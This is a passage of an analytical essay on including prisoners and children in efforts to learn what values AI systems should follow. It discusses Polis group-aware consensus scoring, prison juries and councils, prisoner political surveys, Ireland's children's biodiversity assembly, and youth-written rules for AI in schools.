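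The formula multiplies the groups' figures, so a low figure in any group lowers the whole score, whatever the group's size. The 2023 vote had two opinion groups and a median score of 0.70. The lowest-scoring statement in the public constitution had 0.723, and the cutoff fell there because the list had reached 95 ideas.

If 90 percent of each group supports a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is above the cut-off. Suppose seven prisoners take part, all of them disagree, and the software places them in a group with 593 other people who agree at the usual 90 percent. Agreement in that group drops to 89 percent, and the score drops to 0.80. The statement still passes easily, and nobody would guess from the result that every prisoner had opposed it.

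The result changes if the seven dissenters are treated as their own group. None of them agreed with the statement, but Polis adds one to the number of people who agree and two to the number who voted, so that a handful of votes cannot produce an estimate of exactly 0 or 100 percent. The estimate for the seven is therefore (0 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 1/9, and the statement's score becomes 0.81 × 1/9, or 0.09. The statement has no chance with that score, so the way participants are grouped determines who can veto it.

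The adjustment also lowers the scores of statements that the prisoners like. If all seven agree, the estimate is 8/9, and the score is 0.81 × 8/9, or 0.72. A statement with 90 percent support in two large groups and unanimous support in the third would therefore narrowly miss a fixed cut-off of 0.723. An eighth supportive prisoner would lift it over. But Huang and colleagues worked down a ranking, so if every score fell together, their cut-off would fall too. The prisoners would affect the ranking because a statement would score eight times as high with their unanimous support as with their unanimous opposition.

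In the real vote, seven people would have had even stranger effects, because at about 38 votes each across 275 statements, they would have supplied roughly one vote per statement. The group's estimate would then be 2/3 if that one prisoner agreed and 1/3 if he disagreed. Even 150 prisoners would have supplied only about 21 votes per statement, with a margin of error of about 21 points. An organiser who wants reliable scores from prisoners needs either more than a thousand of them or a shorter list on which everyone votes. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the method works badly with small numbers and put its lower limit at dozens of people.

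Polis wouldn't automatically put prisoners in a group of their own, because it has no data on who is in prison. It places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, tries dividing them into two to five clusters, and keeps the division that separates them best. Prisoners would become a group only if they voted alike and unlike nearly everyone else, and on most questions about chatbots they probably wouldn't. To create such a group, an organiser would have to record who was a prisoner and override the software's grouping.

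### Whether the veto would be fair

Small and colleagues designed the score to protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority, and a prisoner could reasonably ask for that protection. If 900 people who have never been in prison want software to report every mention of a fight, the seven prisoners who would live with the consequences have a strong case for blocking it.

But with the same veto, seven prison officers could block a limit on monitoring, and seven people who dislike a religion could block a rule against insulting it. An organiser who gives the veto to prisoners but not to officers needs a reason other than sympathy. The obvious reason is what prisoners have at stake, but that would justify a veto only on a few statements about prison technology. Officers, victims of crime and prisoners' families also have a stake in that technology, and each extra group makes agreement harder.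 If five groups each agree at 90 percent, the score falls to 0.59.

A veto also cannot add a rule to a constitution, only keep one out. If a rule about monitoring fails, the model will go on behaving as it did before. Seven people are also too few to show reliably what prisoners want. If a prison population splits evenly on a question, about one in 16 random groups of seven will still contain at least six people who disagree, which is enough to block almost any statement.

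A small group's low score would be more useful as a prompt to investigate. The organiser could score prisoners separately, set aside any statement that most of them reject, and find out why they reject it before deciding whether to keep it. A sample of 150 prisoners and a short list of statements are enough for this. Because the organiser still makes the decision, no group can block the rest indefinitely.

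### Who speaks for the group in a discussion

In a discussion, seven people can have more influence than their seven votes, because one good argument may persuade the others. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) answers the question in her title, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, with a "contingent yes." She thinks a disadvantaged group most needs representatives from among its own members when it mistrusts outsiders, when its interests are still unformed, when society has long treated its members as unfit to rule, or when it doubts that the political system is legitimate. Such representation may have drawbacks, which she thinks are most worth accepting in these situations.

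Mansbridge was writing mainly about elected legislators, and only part of her argument carries over to AI. Her point about mistrust applies, because prisoners have plenty of reason to mistrust outsiders who question them. Her point about unformed interests may be even more relevant. No party or pressure group has worked out what prisoners or twelve-year-olds want from a chatbot, so a representative has to draw on experience when an unexpected question arises. A seat on a company's panel does much less than a seat in a legislature to show that someone is fit to rule, since the panel only gives advice.

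If the aim is only to add a missing perspective, one person might be enough. Mansbridge gives several reasons for wanting more. Members of a group develop ideas together, gain confidence from one another's company, and disagree among themselves. They also need someone present in the many committees and subgroups where decisions are influenced. This is hard to achieve in a Deliberative Poll. In one held in 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate policy in 104 small groups. A sample of that size would contain about seven prisoners in proportion to their numbers, so more than 90 of the groups would have no prisoner, and any prisoner who took part would nearly always be the only one in their group.

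### Do advantaged people dominate?

People gain little from attending a meeting if they stay silent. In her own field research in the 1970s, described in *Beyond the Empirical-Normative Divide*, Mansbridge found that women attended meetings at the same rate as men but spoke much less often. At a crisis centre she called Helpline, members from working-class backgrounds were less confident in their verbal skills, and both they and their colleagues thought they had less power.

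The "Shaping Our Future" Deliberative Poll of May 2021 provides more detailed evidence, because software transcribed the small groups. Over two days, 664 young Americans, most of them students, met by video in groups of about ten to discuss electoral reform, a climate jobs programme and economic inequality. Men spoke 34 percent longer than women on the first day and 54 percent longer on the second. White participants spoke 22 percent longer than others on the first day and 27 percent longer on the second. People with less education than bachelor's students had nearly four times the odds of never speaking on the first day, but spoke 26 percent longer than those students on the second. Sex, race and education together explained only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in speaking time.

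Talking more did not reliably change the outcome. In the analysis of the poll, a group counted as dominated on an issue if its average opinion moved towards the view its more advantaged members held at the start. This happened between 48 and 58 percent of the time, depending on how advantage was defined, compared with about 50 percent expected from random movement. Pressure from the most vocal participants had a clear overall effect on only two of eight proposals. It drew others towards the vocal members' view on ranked-choice voting and reduced support for giving vulnerable communities priority in the climate programme.

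This is good news for organisers, but it comes from an unusually controlled setting. In a poll on climate later that year, the same Stanford platform limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted people who had not spoken. At less structured public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) found that well-educated leaders strongly influenced less educated participants. Bachelor's and master's students also differ far less than a prisoner and a retired judge, and the 2021 participants were a convenience sample. The 2021 results support careful moderation, but they can't show that a prisoner would avoid being dominated by higher-status participants.

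A small group's influence also depends on the decision rule. In experiments with small discussion groups, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) found that women's disadvantage in speaking time disappeared when they were numerous or when the group had to decide unanimously. Requiring unanimity gives the others a reason to listen to a lone dissenter, much as group-aware consensus gives a small cluster of voters power over the ranking. But a unanimity rule also lets one stubborn person delay the decision, so it suits a jury of 12 better than a forum of 900.

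### Enclave deliberation

Some theorists would let disadvantaged people talk among themselves first. Nancy Fraser argued in 1990 that subordinate groups have often needed their own spaces to find words for what is wrong. The usual objection to this practice, called enclave deliberation, is that like-minded people who talk only to one another drift towards extremes. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) examined this objection in a case study of a California civic forum on public broadband, whose organisers had recruited people from groups with poor internet access. The participants learned about the subject, gained confidence and considered a range of views without falling into groupthink. They also persuaded outside officials and organisations to take their conclusions seriously.

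Its subject is closer to AI than that of most research on deliberation. But it is one forum, with facilitators and balanced information, and its members could go home afterwards. A prison has its own hierarchy. A man who owes money to another prisoner may agree with whatever his creditor says, and someone convicted of a sexual offence may not want to be noticed. An enclave removes the judge and the officer from the conversation but leaves these pressures in place. Organisers can reduce them by collecting each person's ideas privately before the group meets and holding the final vote by secret ballot.

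### Reserved seats, separate forums and two stages

The simplest way to bring prisoners into a wider discussion is to reserve seats for them. A citizens' jury of 24 that matched population shares would include a prisoner only about one time in six, so even one reserved seat gives prisoners much more than their proportional share. Two or three seats are better, since a lone prisoner has to speak for all prisoners. In a Deliberative Poll with a hundred small groups, the organisers could place three prisoners in each of ten randomly chosen groups. Comparing those groups with the other ninety would give some indication of whether hearing from prisoners changes other people's minds, though ten groups would be enough to detect only a fairly large effect.

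A separate forum keeps prisoners from being outnumbered and is much easier to hold inside a prison. But nobody else has to respond to what they say. The company can accept their report without acting on it, and the wider public never tests their arguments or learns from them.

A two-stage design combines separate and mixed meetings. Prisoners first meet among themselves and agree on proposals, then send some of the group to a mixed forum that has to discuss them. Ireland used a related arrangement for biodiversity, in which a children's assembly passed its recommendations to the adult assembly.

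| Design | Prisoners needed | Route to influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | 2 or 3 on a jury; about 30 in a large forum | Arguing directly with other participants | The others may outtalk or discount them |
| Separate forum | About 30 to measure little but hear most concerns | A report in their own words | Nobody has to answer it |
| Two stages | About 30, of whom five or six go on to the mixed forum | Proposals that others must discuss | Slow and expensive; delegates may not be typical |

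For an AI company, the second stage could be an online vote like the one in 2023. Thirty prisoners would first spend a day discussing how a model should treat people in custody and write ten statements, which the company would add to the seed statements that open the vote. In the 2023 vote, each statement received about 139 votes on average, and Small and colleagues note that statements submitted early tend to collect more votes than later ones. The prisoners would therefore influence what everyone else considers, even though their own votes would barely affect the total.

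This works best for ideas that other people would support once they had thought of them, such as never treating a call to a lawyer as suspicious. It does little for proposals that most of the public dislikes. For those, the mixed forum has to meet in person or by video so that the delegates can explain themselves and answer objections. Before the forum reports, the delegates should take the draft back to the people who sent them, because six prisoners who have spent two days bargaining with outsiders may have given up something that the other 24 would have kept.

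## What happened when people in prison deliberated or were surveyed?

Reserved seats and separate forums help only if prisoners attend, discuss an unfamiliar subject and reach a judgement that others can use. Small groups of prisoners have done this in Australia and England, and tens of thousands in the United States have answered political surveys. These exercises covered health research, prison life and elections. None covered AI, so they can show what is feasible in a prison but not how prisoners would want an AI model to behave.

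### Six juries in Australian prisons

*Ethical issues in conducting health research with people in prison* (Simpson, Guthrie and colleagues, 2025) describes citizens' juries that researchers held in three men's and three women's prisons in Australia between January and May 2019. Fifty prisoners took part, about eight per jury, after volunteering through an expression-of-interest process. They watched recorded presentations by experts, deliberated for almost four hours and then agreed on the main issues. The juries were smaller and shorter than usual. Using recordings meant the experts didn't have to visit six prisons, but jurors can't question a recorded speaker.

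One question was which health problems researchers should study in prisons. All six juries put mental health first. Access to healthcare, alcohol and other drugs, education and infectious diseases also ranked high, according to UNSW, the Sydney university that led the study. *The Lancet Public Health* published these results in 2021.

All six juries put mental health first, but they were not fully independent of one another. Their members had all volunteered, lived with similar prison health services and learned about the subject from recordings. If the recordings dwelt on mental health, that could explain some of the agreement. The directors of Australia's prison health services had also put mental health first when asked for their priorities in *Prison health service directors' views on research priorities and organizational issues* (Simpson, Guthrie and Butler, 2017). Consulting prisoners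 therefore did not change the top priority, but it strengthened the case for funding the research.

The juries also considered what makes health research in prison ethical. The issues they chose repeatedly were:

- giving participants the results of the study;
- involving people with experience of prison in assessing what research should happen there;
- making access to research equal to that in the community;
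- preventing custodial staff from selecting participants;
- keeping answers confidential;
- recognising that people in prison can give informed consent;
- preventing conflicts of interest that could lead prison authorities to censor findings.

Most of this list would apply unchanged to a company that wanted prisoners' views on AI. The point about custodial staff is easy to overlook. If an organiser asks a prison for ten volunteers, an officer may pick ten men he has time to find and expects to behave. Men in segregation and men who complain a lot are unlikely to be picked, though they may have the most to say about software that sets security levels. Censorship is also a risk, especially if the prison that grants access has bought the company's product.

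The jurors' view of consent should be read with more caution, because all of them had agreed to take part and people who distrusted the researchers had presumably stayed away. Their conclusion is good evidence that some prisoners object to being treated as incapable of deciding, but it doesn't show how many others would feel pressured into agreeing.

Fifty volunteers are also not enough to estimate how common a priority is among prisoners, since even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. All six juries met in prisons, so their answers can't be compared with those of an outside jury to see whether imprisonment made a difference. And because a jury reports what its members agreed on, it is unclear how many people changed their minds or simply gave way. But the juries did show that the format works in a prison. UNSW describes them as the first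 of their kind, and Tony Butler, one of the researchers, said getting clearance had not been easy.

In a later project in New South Wales, prisoners helped suggest ideas, but others chose among them. In 2024, 54 prisoners and 53 staff discussed stories about imaginary people and suggested what would help them look after their health. *Application of co-design to develop and prioritise health literacy-informed action ideas* reports that they made more than a thousand suggestions, from which the researchers identified 260 ideas. Staff then rated the ideas for importance and feasibility, and 43 senior leaders prioritised 109 of them at a workshop. OpenAI divided the work similarly for its 2025 survey.

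### Elected councils in three English prisons

The Australian jurors advised researchers, but in some English prisons, prisoners have sat on councils that deliberate every month with prison managers. User Voice, a non-profit organisation founded in 2009, sets up these councils and employs former prisoners to run them. Schmidt (2020), in *Democratising Democracy*, studied three of them between 2012 and 2014 and carried out 112 interviews with prisoners, staff and User Voice employees. Birmingham was a crowded prison of about 1,500 men that a private company had just taken over. Aylesbury held about 400 men aged 18 to 21, and Maidstone held about 600 men, at first mostly men convicted of sex offences and later only foreign nationals.

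User Voice's employees spend months asking prisoners and staff what needs to improve. They then form parties around the main issues, such as resettlement or education, and each party writes a manifesto. Prisoners and staff vote for a party instead of a person, which makes it harder for a popular or frightening individual to win a seat. The ballot papers are colour-coded for people who read poorly. Everyone in the prison can vote, including men awaiting trial and men in segregation. Where Schmidt has separate figures for prisoners, their turnout ranged from 53 to 75 percent, and most of them were voting for the first time.

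The parties share 15 to 20 council seats in proportion to their votes. Members meet weekly to prepare, then present proposals at a monthly meeting chaired by the governor or a deputy. Each proposal must address a concern of the whole community, offer a solution and estimate the money and staff time needed. The managers usually approve about one a month and must explain any refusal.

Managers learned new facts from these meetings. In one prison, senior staff planned to put association, the time when prisoners can leave their cells and mix, in the morning, assuming the men would like to chat over their first cup of tea. The men explained that they used the time to phone relatives, who were at work in the morning, and to shower after a day in the kitchen or the gym. Living in the prison was enough to know this, but staff who went home at night were unlikely to think of it.

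The councils achieved some practical changes. Maidstone had run separate regimes for foreign nationals and for prisoners convicted of sex offences. The council persuaded the prison to combine them, which it did largely without trouble. At Aylesbury, about one prisoner in ten was a father, but staff had made no provision for this until the council obtained visiting days for fathers and their children. When tension rose on one Aylesbury wing, managers asked council members why, learned that an officer had been waking the men at night, and moved him to another post. Dozens of other Aylesbury proposals stalled because the prison had too few staff or ministers had set the rules nationally. For example, the council couldn't review prisoners' pay or shop prices.

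Staff kept most of the power. Governors decided which proposals to adopt, and officers had to unlock the men before they could attend a meeting. At Maidstone in 2013, two staff members asked a party leader to raise a problem with the new timetable. When he did, a manager reprimanded him within earshot of those staff and accused him of behaviour that could be considered "seditious". The party leader resigned from the council, and all the staff who had volunteered to help it withdrew.

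Schmidt added questions about the councils to surveys of randomly chosen prisoners and willing staff at the other two prisons. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

| Statement | Who answered | Birmingham, 2013 | Aylesbury, 2013 | Aylesbury, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council benefits the whole prison | Prisoners | 46 | 21 | 29 |
| The council benefits the whole prison | Staff | 41 | 42 | 32 |
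| Staff take the council seriously | Prisoners | 28 | 16 | 13 |
| The council gives prisoners too much power | Staff | 45 | 18 | 14 |

Many respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, probably because they knew little about the council. Its members were far more enthusiastic, and some said it had saved them. Other prisoners often saw unfairness and favouritism, particularly where time and staff were scarce. An AI company that invites thirty men to an interesting day of discussion could cause similar resentment among the hundreds it leaves out, and choosing the thirty by lottery would help.

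Whether the councils improved the prisons as a whole is less clear. At Birmingham, prisoners' average rating of how humanely the prison treated them rose from 2.76 to 2.97 on a five-point scale between 2011 and 2013. But the first council election was only in September 2012, and the new management was making many other changes. Aylesbury's ratings showed no significant trend.

These councils would be useful to an AI developer mainly as hosts, because they already have facilitators whom prisoners trust, regular meetings and voters to consult. Their record of changing prison life is a weaker guide to how much they could influence a developer. A governor can change a visiting day within weeks, while a developer works far from the prison and may take months to retrain a model.

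Prisoners can also learn to discuss public policy without a standing council. National Issues Forums, an American network, publishes guides that set out several approaches to a problem and the drawbacks of each, and trains moderators to lead groups through them. In 2013 a prison in Huntingdon, Pennsylvania, hosted this training. Training sessions don't measure what prisoners think, but an AI developer could write a guide in the same format, such as one on what phone-monitoring software should report, and a group with a trained moderator could use it with little outside help.

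### Political surveys by magazine and tablet

Surveys have reached far more prisoners than juries and councils have. Before the 2020 US election, The Marshall Project, a non-profit news organisation that covers criminal justice, and the online magazine Slate asked people in prisons and jails about their politics. According to The Marshall Project's *How We Pulled Off A Groundbreaking Political Survey Behind Bars*, the organisers printed the questions on a tear-out page of *News Inside*, a magazine for prisoners, and enclosed a stamped envelope. They also put a digital version on tablets from Edovo, a company then working in 142 facilities in 25 states.

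The organisers hoped for 1,000 replies and received more than 8,000. About 7,600 came by tablet. By the time the results appeared, volunteers and staff had also typed in 650 paper replies, about one for every 46 magazines mailed. Some prisoners photocopied the form for others who could not get the magazine, and one copied the questions out by hand.

The replies did not represent all prisoners. Only 20 percent of respondents identified as Black, compared with 33 percent of people in state prisons, and a disproportionate number were in Republican-leaning states. The Marshall Project's *What Do We Really Know About the Politics of People Behind Bars?* also warns that people who already followed politics may have been more likely to answer. Because replies were still arriving, the organisers did not weight them and mostly reported results by group.

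*Survey of the Incarcerated* (2020), by Incite, a research institute at Columbia University, found that Donald Trump was the most popular single candidate among prisoners, with 30 percent. The ten Democrats still on the list had 43 percent between them, and the other 27 percent of prisoners did not know or would not vote. These results contradicted many people's assumption that prisoners would overwhelmingly support Democrats.

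The 2024 survey was much bigger, with more than 54,000 respondents in 785 prisons and jails across 45 states and the District of Columbia (The Marshall Project, 2024). That is close to 3 percent of everyone in US prisons and jails. Trump led Joe Biden by 50 percent to 18 in Incite's *Survey of the Incarcerated* (2024), which draws on more than 40,000 of the respondents. After Biden withdrew, Trump led Kamala Harris by 46 percent to 33 in a smaller second survey (Tacoma Daily Index, *Survey finds strong support for Trump among WA prison population*, 2024).

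The sample of 54,000 was not random, so we can't assume it has the margin of error of less than half a percentage point that a random sample of that size would have. Two tablet companies delivered the 2024 questions, and people chose whether to answer them (The Marshall Project, 2024). In Ohio, Black people made up 46 percent of the prison population but only 24 percent of the respondents in prison, according to The Marshall Project's *For many in Ohio prisons and jails Trump gets their votes* (2024).

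A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the second survey, 28 percent of Black respondents nationally chose Trump and 51 percent chose Harris, while 60 percent of white respondents chose Trump and 24 percent chose Harris, according to Prison Legal News. Suppose Ohio's prisoners had the same preferences, and everyone who was not Black answered as white respondents did. Trump would then lead by about 22 points if Black people made up 24 percent of the sample, but by only about 9 if they made up 46 percent, their true share. Weighting could correct this imbalance, but it could not supply the views of people who never had a tablet.

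### Do prisoners think differently from the public?

Prisoners' presidential preferences look fairly typical for people of their sex, race and education. Counting only people who chose Trump or Harris, 58 percent of respondents chose Trump, compared with about 56 percent of men in that November's exit polls. On the same basis, 71 percent of white respondents chose him, close to his share among white men without a degree. Black respondents differed more, with 35 percent choosing Trump, compared with about 21 percent of Black men in the exit polls. These comparisons are loose because exit polls cover only people who voted, and 57 percent of the prisoners in the 2020 survey had never voted.

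Party labels are a poorer guide to prisoners' opinions on particular policies. In 2020, three-quarters of Republicans in prison supported a higher minimum wage, compared with 43 percent of Republican voters outside. Just over half of Democrats in prison wanted to ban assault weapons, compared with 88 percent of Democrats outside. Low incomes probably explain much of the gap on the minimum wage, because poorer Republicans outside prison also tend to favour raising it.

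The gap is wider on prisoners' own rights. Polls show that most Americans oppose letting people vote from prison. Among prisoners, 75 percent supported it regardless of the crime in 2020 and 56 percent did in 2024, but the question had changed. In 2020 the options were yes, no or no opinion. The 2024 survey also let people say that voting rights should return after release, and 34 percent chose that. Some of the difference may reflect who answered, but much of it probably comes from the extra options. A yes-or-no question to prisoners about AI monitoring would probably have the same problem.

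If opinions about AI follow this pattern, prisoners will divide much as other people do on whether a chatbot should discuss politics or write erotica, and will differ from them most on software used in prisons. This is only a guess based on surveys about other subjects, but it would be cheap to test. An organiser could put five questions about chatbots and five about prison technology on the same tablets and compare prisoners' answers with those of people outside.

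Many prisoners also feel able to take part in politics and have practice working together. In Incite's 2024 figures, 67 percent agreed that they had the skills and knowledge to take part in politics, although people who doubted it may have ignored the survey. Some 78 percent had met with other prisoners at least once to deal with a problem they faced. Yet 73 percent had never campaigned for any cause outside the prison.

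### Getting questions in and answers out

Most prisoners have no access to the open internet, and only some facilities let them send electronic messages. Researchers can instead survey them on a closed tablet system if the provider cooperates. *Gathering health perspectives of the justice involved* describes a health survey of 1,888 people in 35 jails, conducted on secure tablets. Paper surveys can reach people without a tablet, but somebody has to type in the answers.

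US prisons commonly charge for messages and calls, so an exercise that requires either may also leave out people who can't afford them. Edovo's tablets cost prisoners nothing, and the stamped envelopes meant that people who answered on paper didn't have to pay for postage.

Prison staff or contractors can usually monitor these systems too. That may not matter for questions about a president, but it does for questions about monitoring software, particularly if the company that supplies the tablet also sells the software. A paper survey in a sealed envelope is safer for those questions.

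Schmidt notes that even official complaints can hurt a prisoner in England, who may get a record as a "persistent complainer" that can affect his privileges and his chance of a transfer he wants. She promised her interviewees confidentiality except for serious crimes, serious harm and serious threats to the prison's security. An AI company would need similar exceptions, which would complicate a discussion of monitoring. If a prisoner explains how people get round the monitoring software, his answer may be very useful, but the facilitator may have to report it. Organisers should therefore ask what the software gets wrong, but not how to evade it.

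Prisoners also move. While Maidstone was changing its population in 2014, up to 15 men arrived in a day from other prisons. If a tenth of a prison's population left each month (an invented figure), more than a quarter of the people who answered a first questionnaire would be gone by a second one three months later. A Deliberative Poll therefore needs to finish within days, and a company that wants to report back should ask participants where to send the results if they are transferred or released.

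Lockdowns cancelled some of Schmidt's visits, and gate staff at two prisons changed their minds from day to day about whether she could bring in a voice recorder. Maidstone prison refused to let her interview prisoners alone, even though the national prison research committee had approved her study. An organiser who relies on an AI interviewer should also bring the questions on paper.

Since the pandemic moved hearings online, legislative committees in Maine and Washington State have heard testimony by video from people in prison. The prison provides a room and a connection, and legislators can ask the witness questions, which a paper form doesn't allow. Testimony is public, however, so it suits people who are willing to give up their anonymity, and it doesn't produce a representative sample. The prison also still controls the room. A prison that allows remote testimony already has the equipment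 for prisoners to take reserved seats in a mixed online forum, such as a Deliberative Poll.

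## What happened when children deliberated, including about AI?

Most children go to school, so organisers can reach them far more easily than prisoners. The harder task is to explain an unfamiliar subject to a seven-year-old and record her opinion without replacing it with an adult's. The best-studied attempt, held in Ireland in 2022, dealt with biodiversity. Children in Scotland, the United States and Northern Ireland have discussed AI itself, so this evidence is closer to value elicitation than any from prisons.

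### Ireland's assembly on biodiversity

In 2022 the Irish government convened 99 randomly chosen adults to recommend how the state should respond to biodiversity loss. Because nobody under 18 could join, a government department paid for a second assembly, the Children and Young People's Assembly on Biodiversity Loss, whose 35 members, aged 7 to 17, met over two weekends that October. According to its *Final Report* (2023), the organisers, mostly from two Irish universities, invited applications because it is difficult to recruit children through random phone numbers or postal addresses, as adult assemblies often do. They received 510 applications, from which a computer drew 35 at random, in proportions that matched the census on gender, age, region, ethnicity, disability, and urban or rural home.

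This draw selected a balanced group from the applicants, but it could not make the group typical of Irish children, because only about one child in 2,400 had applied. Most applicants presumably already cared about nature or had parents who did. *Children and young people's assemblies* (Mallon, Molay and colleagues, 2025) reports that some parents applied on a child's behalf and told the child only after the draw.

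Children also helped to design the assembly. Nine Young Advisors aged 8 to 16 joined the project in June and met the adults online twice a month. The youngest proposed admitting seven-year-olds, because adults often leave younger children out and she thought these children could manage with the right support. The advisors wrote a code of conduct for the adults, tested ideas for activities and helped to run the two weekends. They were not members of the assembly and did not decide its recommendations.

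Members belonged to two groups. One was for company and support, and its members were about the same age. The other mixed all ages and studied one cause of biodiversity loss, such as pollution or invasive species. The group on overexploitation played a fishing game in which a napkin was the boat and jelly beans were the fish. In the first round the children caught all the fish but one. When they played again, they left some fish to catch the next year and tried a one-year fishing ban. The game taught them the problem of a shared resource without any reading.

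Between the weekends, members mapped the wildlife in their own neighbourhoods, and some interviewed older people about what had disappeared. They then acted out a public meeting about 40 new homes in an invented town, where the builders would have to straighten a river. Each child received a card with a role, such as farmer, developer or councillor, and had to argue from that person's position. Afterwards the children talked about people who might need help to change, including those who live off the land and sea.

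The mixed-age groups wrote more than 100 calls to action, many of them duplicates. Adults sorted these overnight and drafted a shorter text, which the members revised and agreed on the next morning. The final text contained a vision, six key messages and 58 calls to action. Staff also condensed the public's views in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises, but in Ireland the participants could see what the adults had done and correct it.

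On November 5, six members presented the results to the adult assembly, which finished the following January. Scotland had linked its two groups more closely a year earlier. More than 100 children aged 7 to 14 took part online in its climate assembly, and the adults' final report to the Scottish Parliament included all 42 of the children's calls with the adults' own recommendations (Mallon and colleagues, 2025). The Netherlands paired a climate assembly of 175 people aged 17 to 87 with a summit for 60 children and young people, according to CRIN's *Making (Deliberative) Waves*. The Government of Ireland's *Report on Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* counts more than 90 percent of the two Irish assemblies' recommendations as implemented or in progress, which is generous because it includes recommendations that existing policies only partly reflect.

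### What the members said afterwards

Mallon and colleagues held group discussions with members within two months of the assembly and again a year later, with the children's assent and their parents' consent. Members said adults usually ignored them, but the assembly had been different. Seven- and eight-year-olds valued the fun. One participant pointed out that shy people could write their ideas down or share them privately, and that these ideas still reached the final list. Another, aged 9 to 12, said the older children got more information but the younger ones could still follow.

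Some of the children were still working on the subject a year later. One was trying to persuade her village to plant a tiny forest behind the school but had received no reply. Another had warned the leader of a local clean-up group about weedkiller. A child in the youngest group had noticed that some people saw the members as "a bunch of kids that think we can do an adult job".

Deane, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *This is about every child's future!*, also invited parents to a group interview and concluded that clear information and time to talk made members more confident in forming and voicing opinions. Both studies are good evidence that a seven-year-old can enjoy such an assembly and feel part of it, but weaker evidence about the quality of her judgement. The researchers had helped to run the assembly, as Mallon and colleagues acknowledge, and children may be reluctant to criticise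 people who gave them two exciting weekends. Both studies also relied on discussions held afterwards, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. A short questionnaire before the first weekend and after the second, as in a Deliberative Poll, would have helped show this.

### Primary-school children and AI

While the Irish assembly was meeting, Children's Parliament, a Scottish organisation, was introducing AI to primary-school children. Its *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* describes this work with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, between September 2022 and March 2023. The 87 children were aged 7 to 11 and attended schools in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Stirling and Shetland. Whole classes took part, so the project included children with no particular interest in computers. The adults then chose 13 children as "Investigators", for their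 enthusiasm or because they might benefit educationally or socially. The Investigators met the adults online for six 90-minute sessions and reported their classmates' views.

The children knew little about AI at first. Of the 78 who answered an initial survey, 11 were confident they knew what it was. One ten-year-old thought the school bell was probably AI. The adults introduced the subject with YouTube's recommendations and a game in which children wrote rules for a cat flap that had to recognise cats. Between the online sessions, the children completed activity packs posted to each class.

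In one activity, the children gathered data at their own schools and designed a "Playground Predictor" to decide what equipment a playground needed. A ten-year-old in Stirling predicted that because older children used the playground more, the system would keep choosing what they liked, and the younger ones would have no way to object. Engineers call this a feedback loop. Other children wanted the predictor to provide for disabled children, and asked how a system could understand a child if it relied on information from years before.

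Four themes emerged: AI in education, fairness and bias, safety and security, and the future of AI. The children were excited about AI that could protect the environment or help people learn, but worried about companies that collect children's data or tempt them to spend money. They had far more trouble saying how children should take part in decisions about AI. When the adults asked, most either mentioned the project they were already in or weren't sure. An organiser would probably learn more by showing children two chatbot answers than by asking how a company should consult them.

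In March 2023 the Investigators presented their work at a conference of more than 400 people who work with AI. In the second stage, Children's Parliament held workshops with AI professionals, and the children developed 12 calls to action. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Children and AI Project* describes a 2024 follow-up survey that asked more than 500 school staff how prepared they felt to discuss AI with children. By the end of the project in 2025, 140 children had taken part (Children's Parliament (2026)).

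In a much smaller exercise, children considered more directly how an AI system should behave. *When Children Design AI* (MyData, 2025) reports on a workshop at the annual conference of MyData, which campaigns for people's control over their personal data. Seven children aged 7 to 10 drew posters of their ideal AI assistant. They wanted one that appears only when needed, makes them think instead of giving them easy answers, and respects their independence while letting parents stay involved. One ten-year-old also programmed a prototype.

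Seven children, some with parents in the room, can't represent anyone else, but the method suits this age group well. A child can draw an assistant and explain what it should never do without understanding how companies train models, and her explanation helps answer the main question of value elicitation.

### Teenagers writing rules

The American exercise had older participants and a more formal procedure. In July 2026, 98 students from all 50 states, most of them in their last two years of high school, met in a replica of the US Senate chamber in Boston to write rules for AI in schools. Their school leaders had handpicked them, according to NPR's *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* (2026). The students had sent in proposals beforehand, and four subcommittees turned these into a bill with sections on students, educators, administrators and families. More than 50 of the students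 gave speeches before the final vote, according to *Students from All 50 States Approve AI Policy Recommendations* (2026) by AASA, the national association of school superintendents, which helped organise the event.

The students passed the bill, the Students First Act, by 82 votes to 16. (The file name of the published text, the Student Senate's *The STUDENTS FIRST Act* (2026), gives the vote as 84 to 14.) It has no legal force. AASA's *Students from All 50 States Produce National Framework for AI* (2026) lists its main provisions:

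- students of any age may not use AI to produce written or artistic assignments;
- from ninth grade, when most students are about 14, they may use it to brainstorm, study and edit if the teacher permits;
- schools must teach how AI works before students start using digital devices;
- students may appeal if a school accuses them of misusing AI, and people must review the evidence;
- schools may not let AI alone decide grades or discipline;
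- high-school students who decline to use AI must get an alternative assignment.

Several of these rules are stricter than an adult might expect from teenagers. The students rejected a rule that would have given parents a full veto over their children's use of AI. A student from North Carolina argued that many adults don't know what AI is. Others proposed compulsory lessons on AI. Two students objected that teachers were already short of resources and that poorer schools could not pay, so the bill calls for the federal government to contribute.

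NPR reports that one of the more passionate debates concerned students who turn to a school chatbot for emotional support. Some argued that a student who confides something about her sexuality or mental health should be able to trust the chatbot to keep it private. Dylan Dornack of Iowa replied that the chatbot must alert a person when a student is suicidal, even if she fears being outed. His side won, and under the bill, a school chatbot that detects a need for emotional support should alert school officials instead of providing that support itself.

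The students voted on the whole bill, so the vote doesn't show how many supported that rule. The bill also contained contradictions. AASA's *The Students First Act* (2026) reproduces a general provision that nothing in the bill shall infringe teachers' professional judgement in running their classrooms, but other provisions specify what teachers must allow. Ethan Liu of West Virginia had planned to vote against the bill because of conflicts like this, but changed his mind after the organisers gave the students extra time to fix some of them.

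In Northern Ireland, teenagers responded to the government's strategy for AI in public services after adults had drafted it. Children's Law Centre's *Young People's Voices* (2026), published in November, gathers the views of its youth panel, whose members are 14 to 17, and a few other young people. The draft strategy did not mention children. Staff ran focus groups and surveys based on its themes, then wrote the response, using many of the participants' own words.

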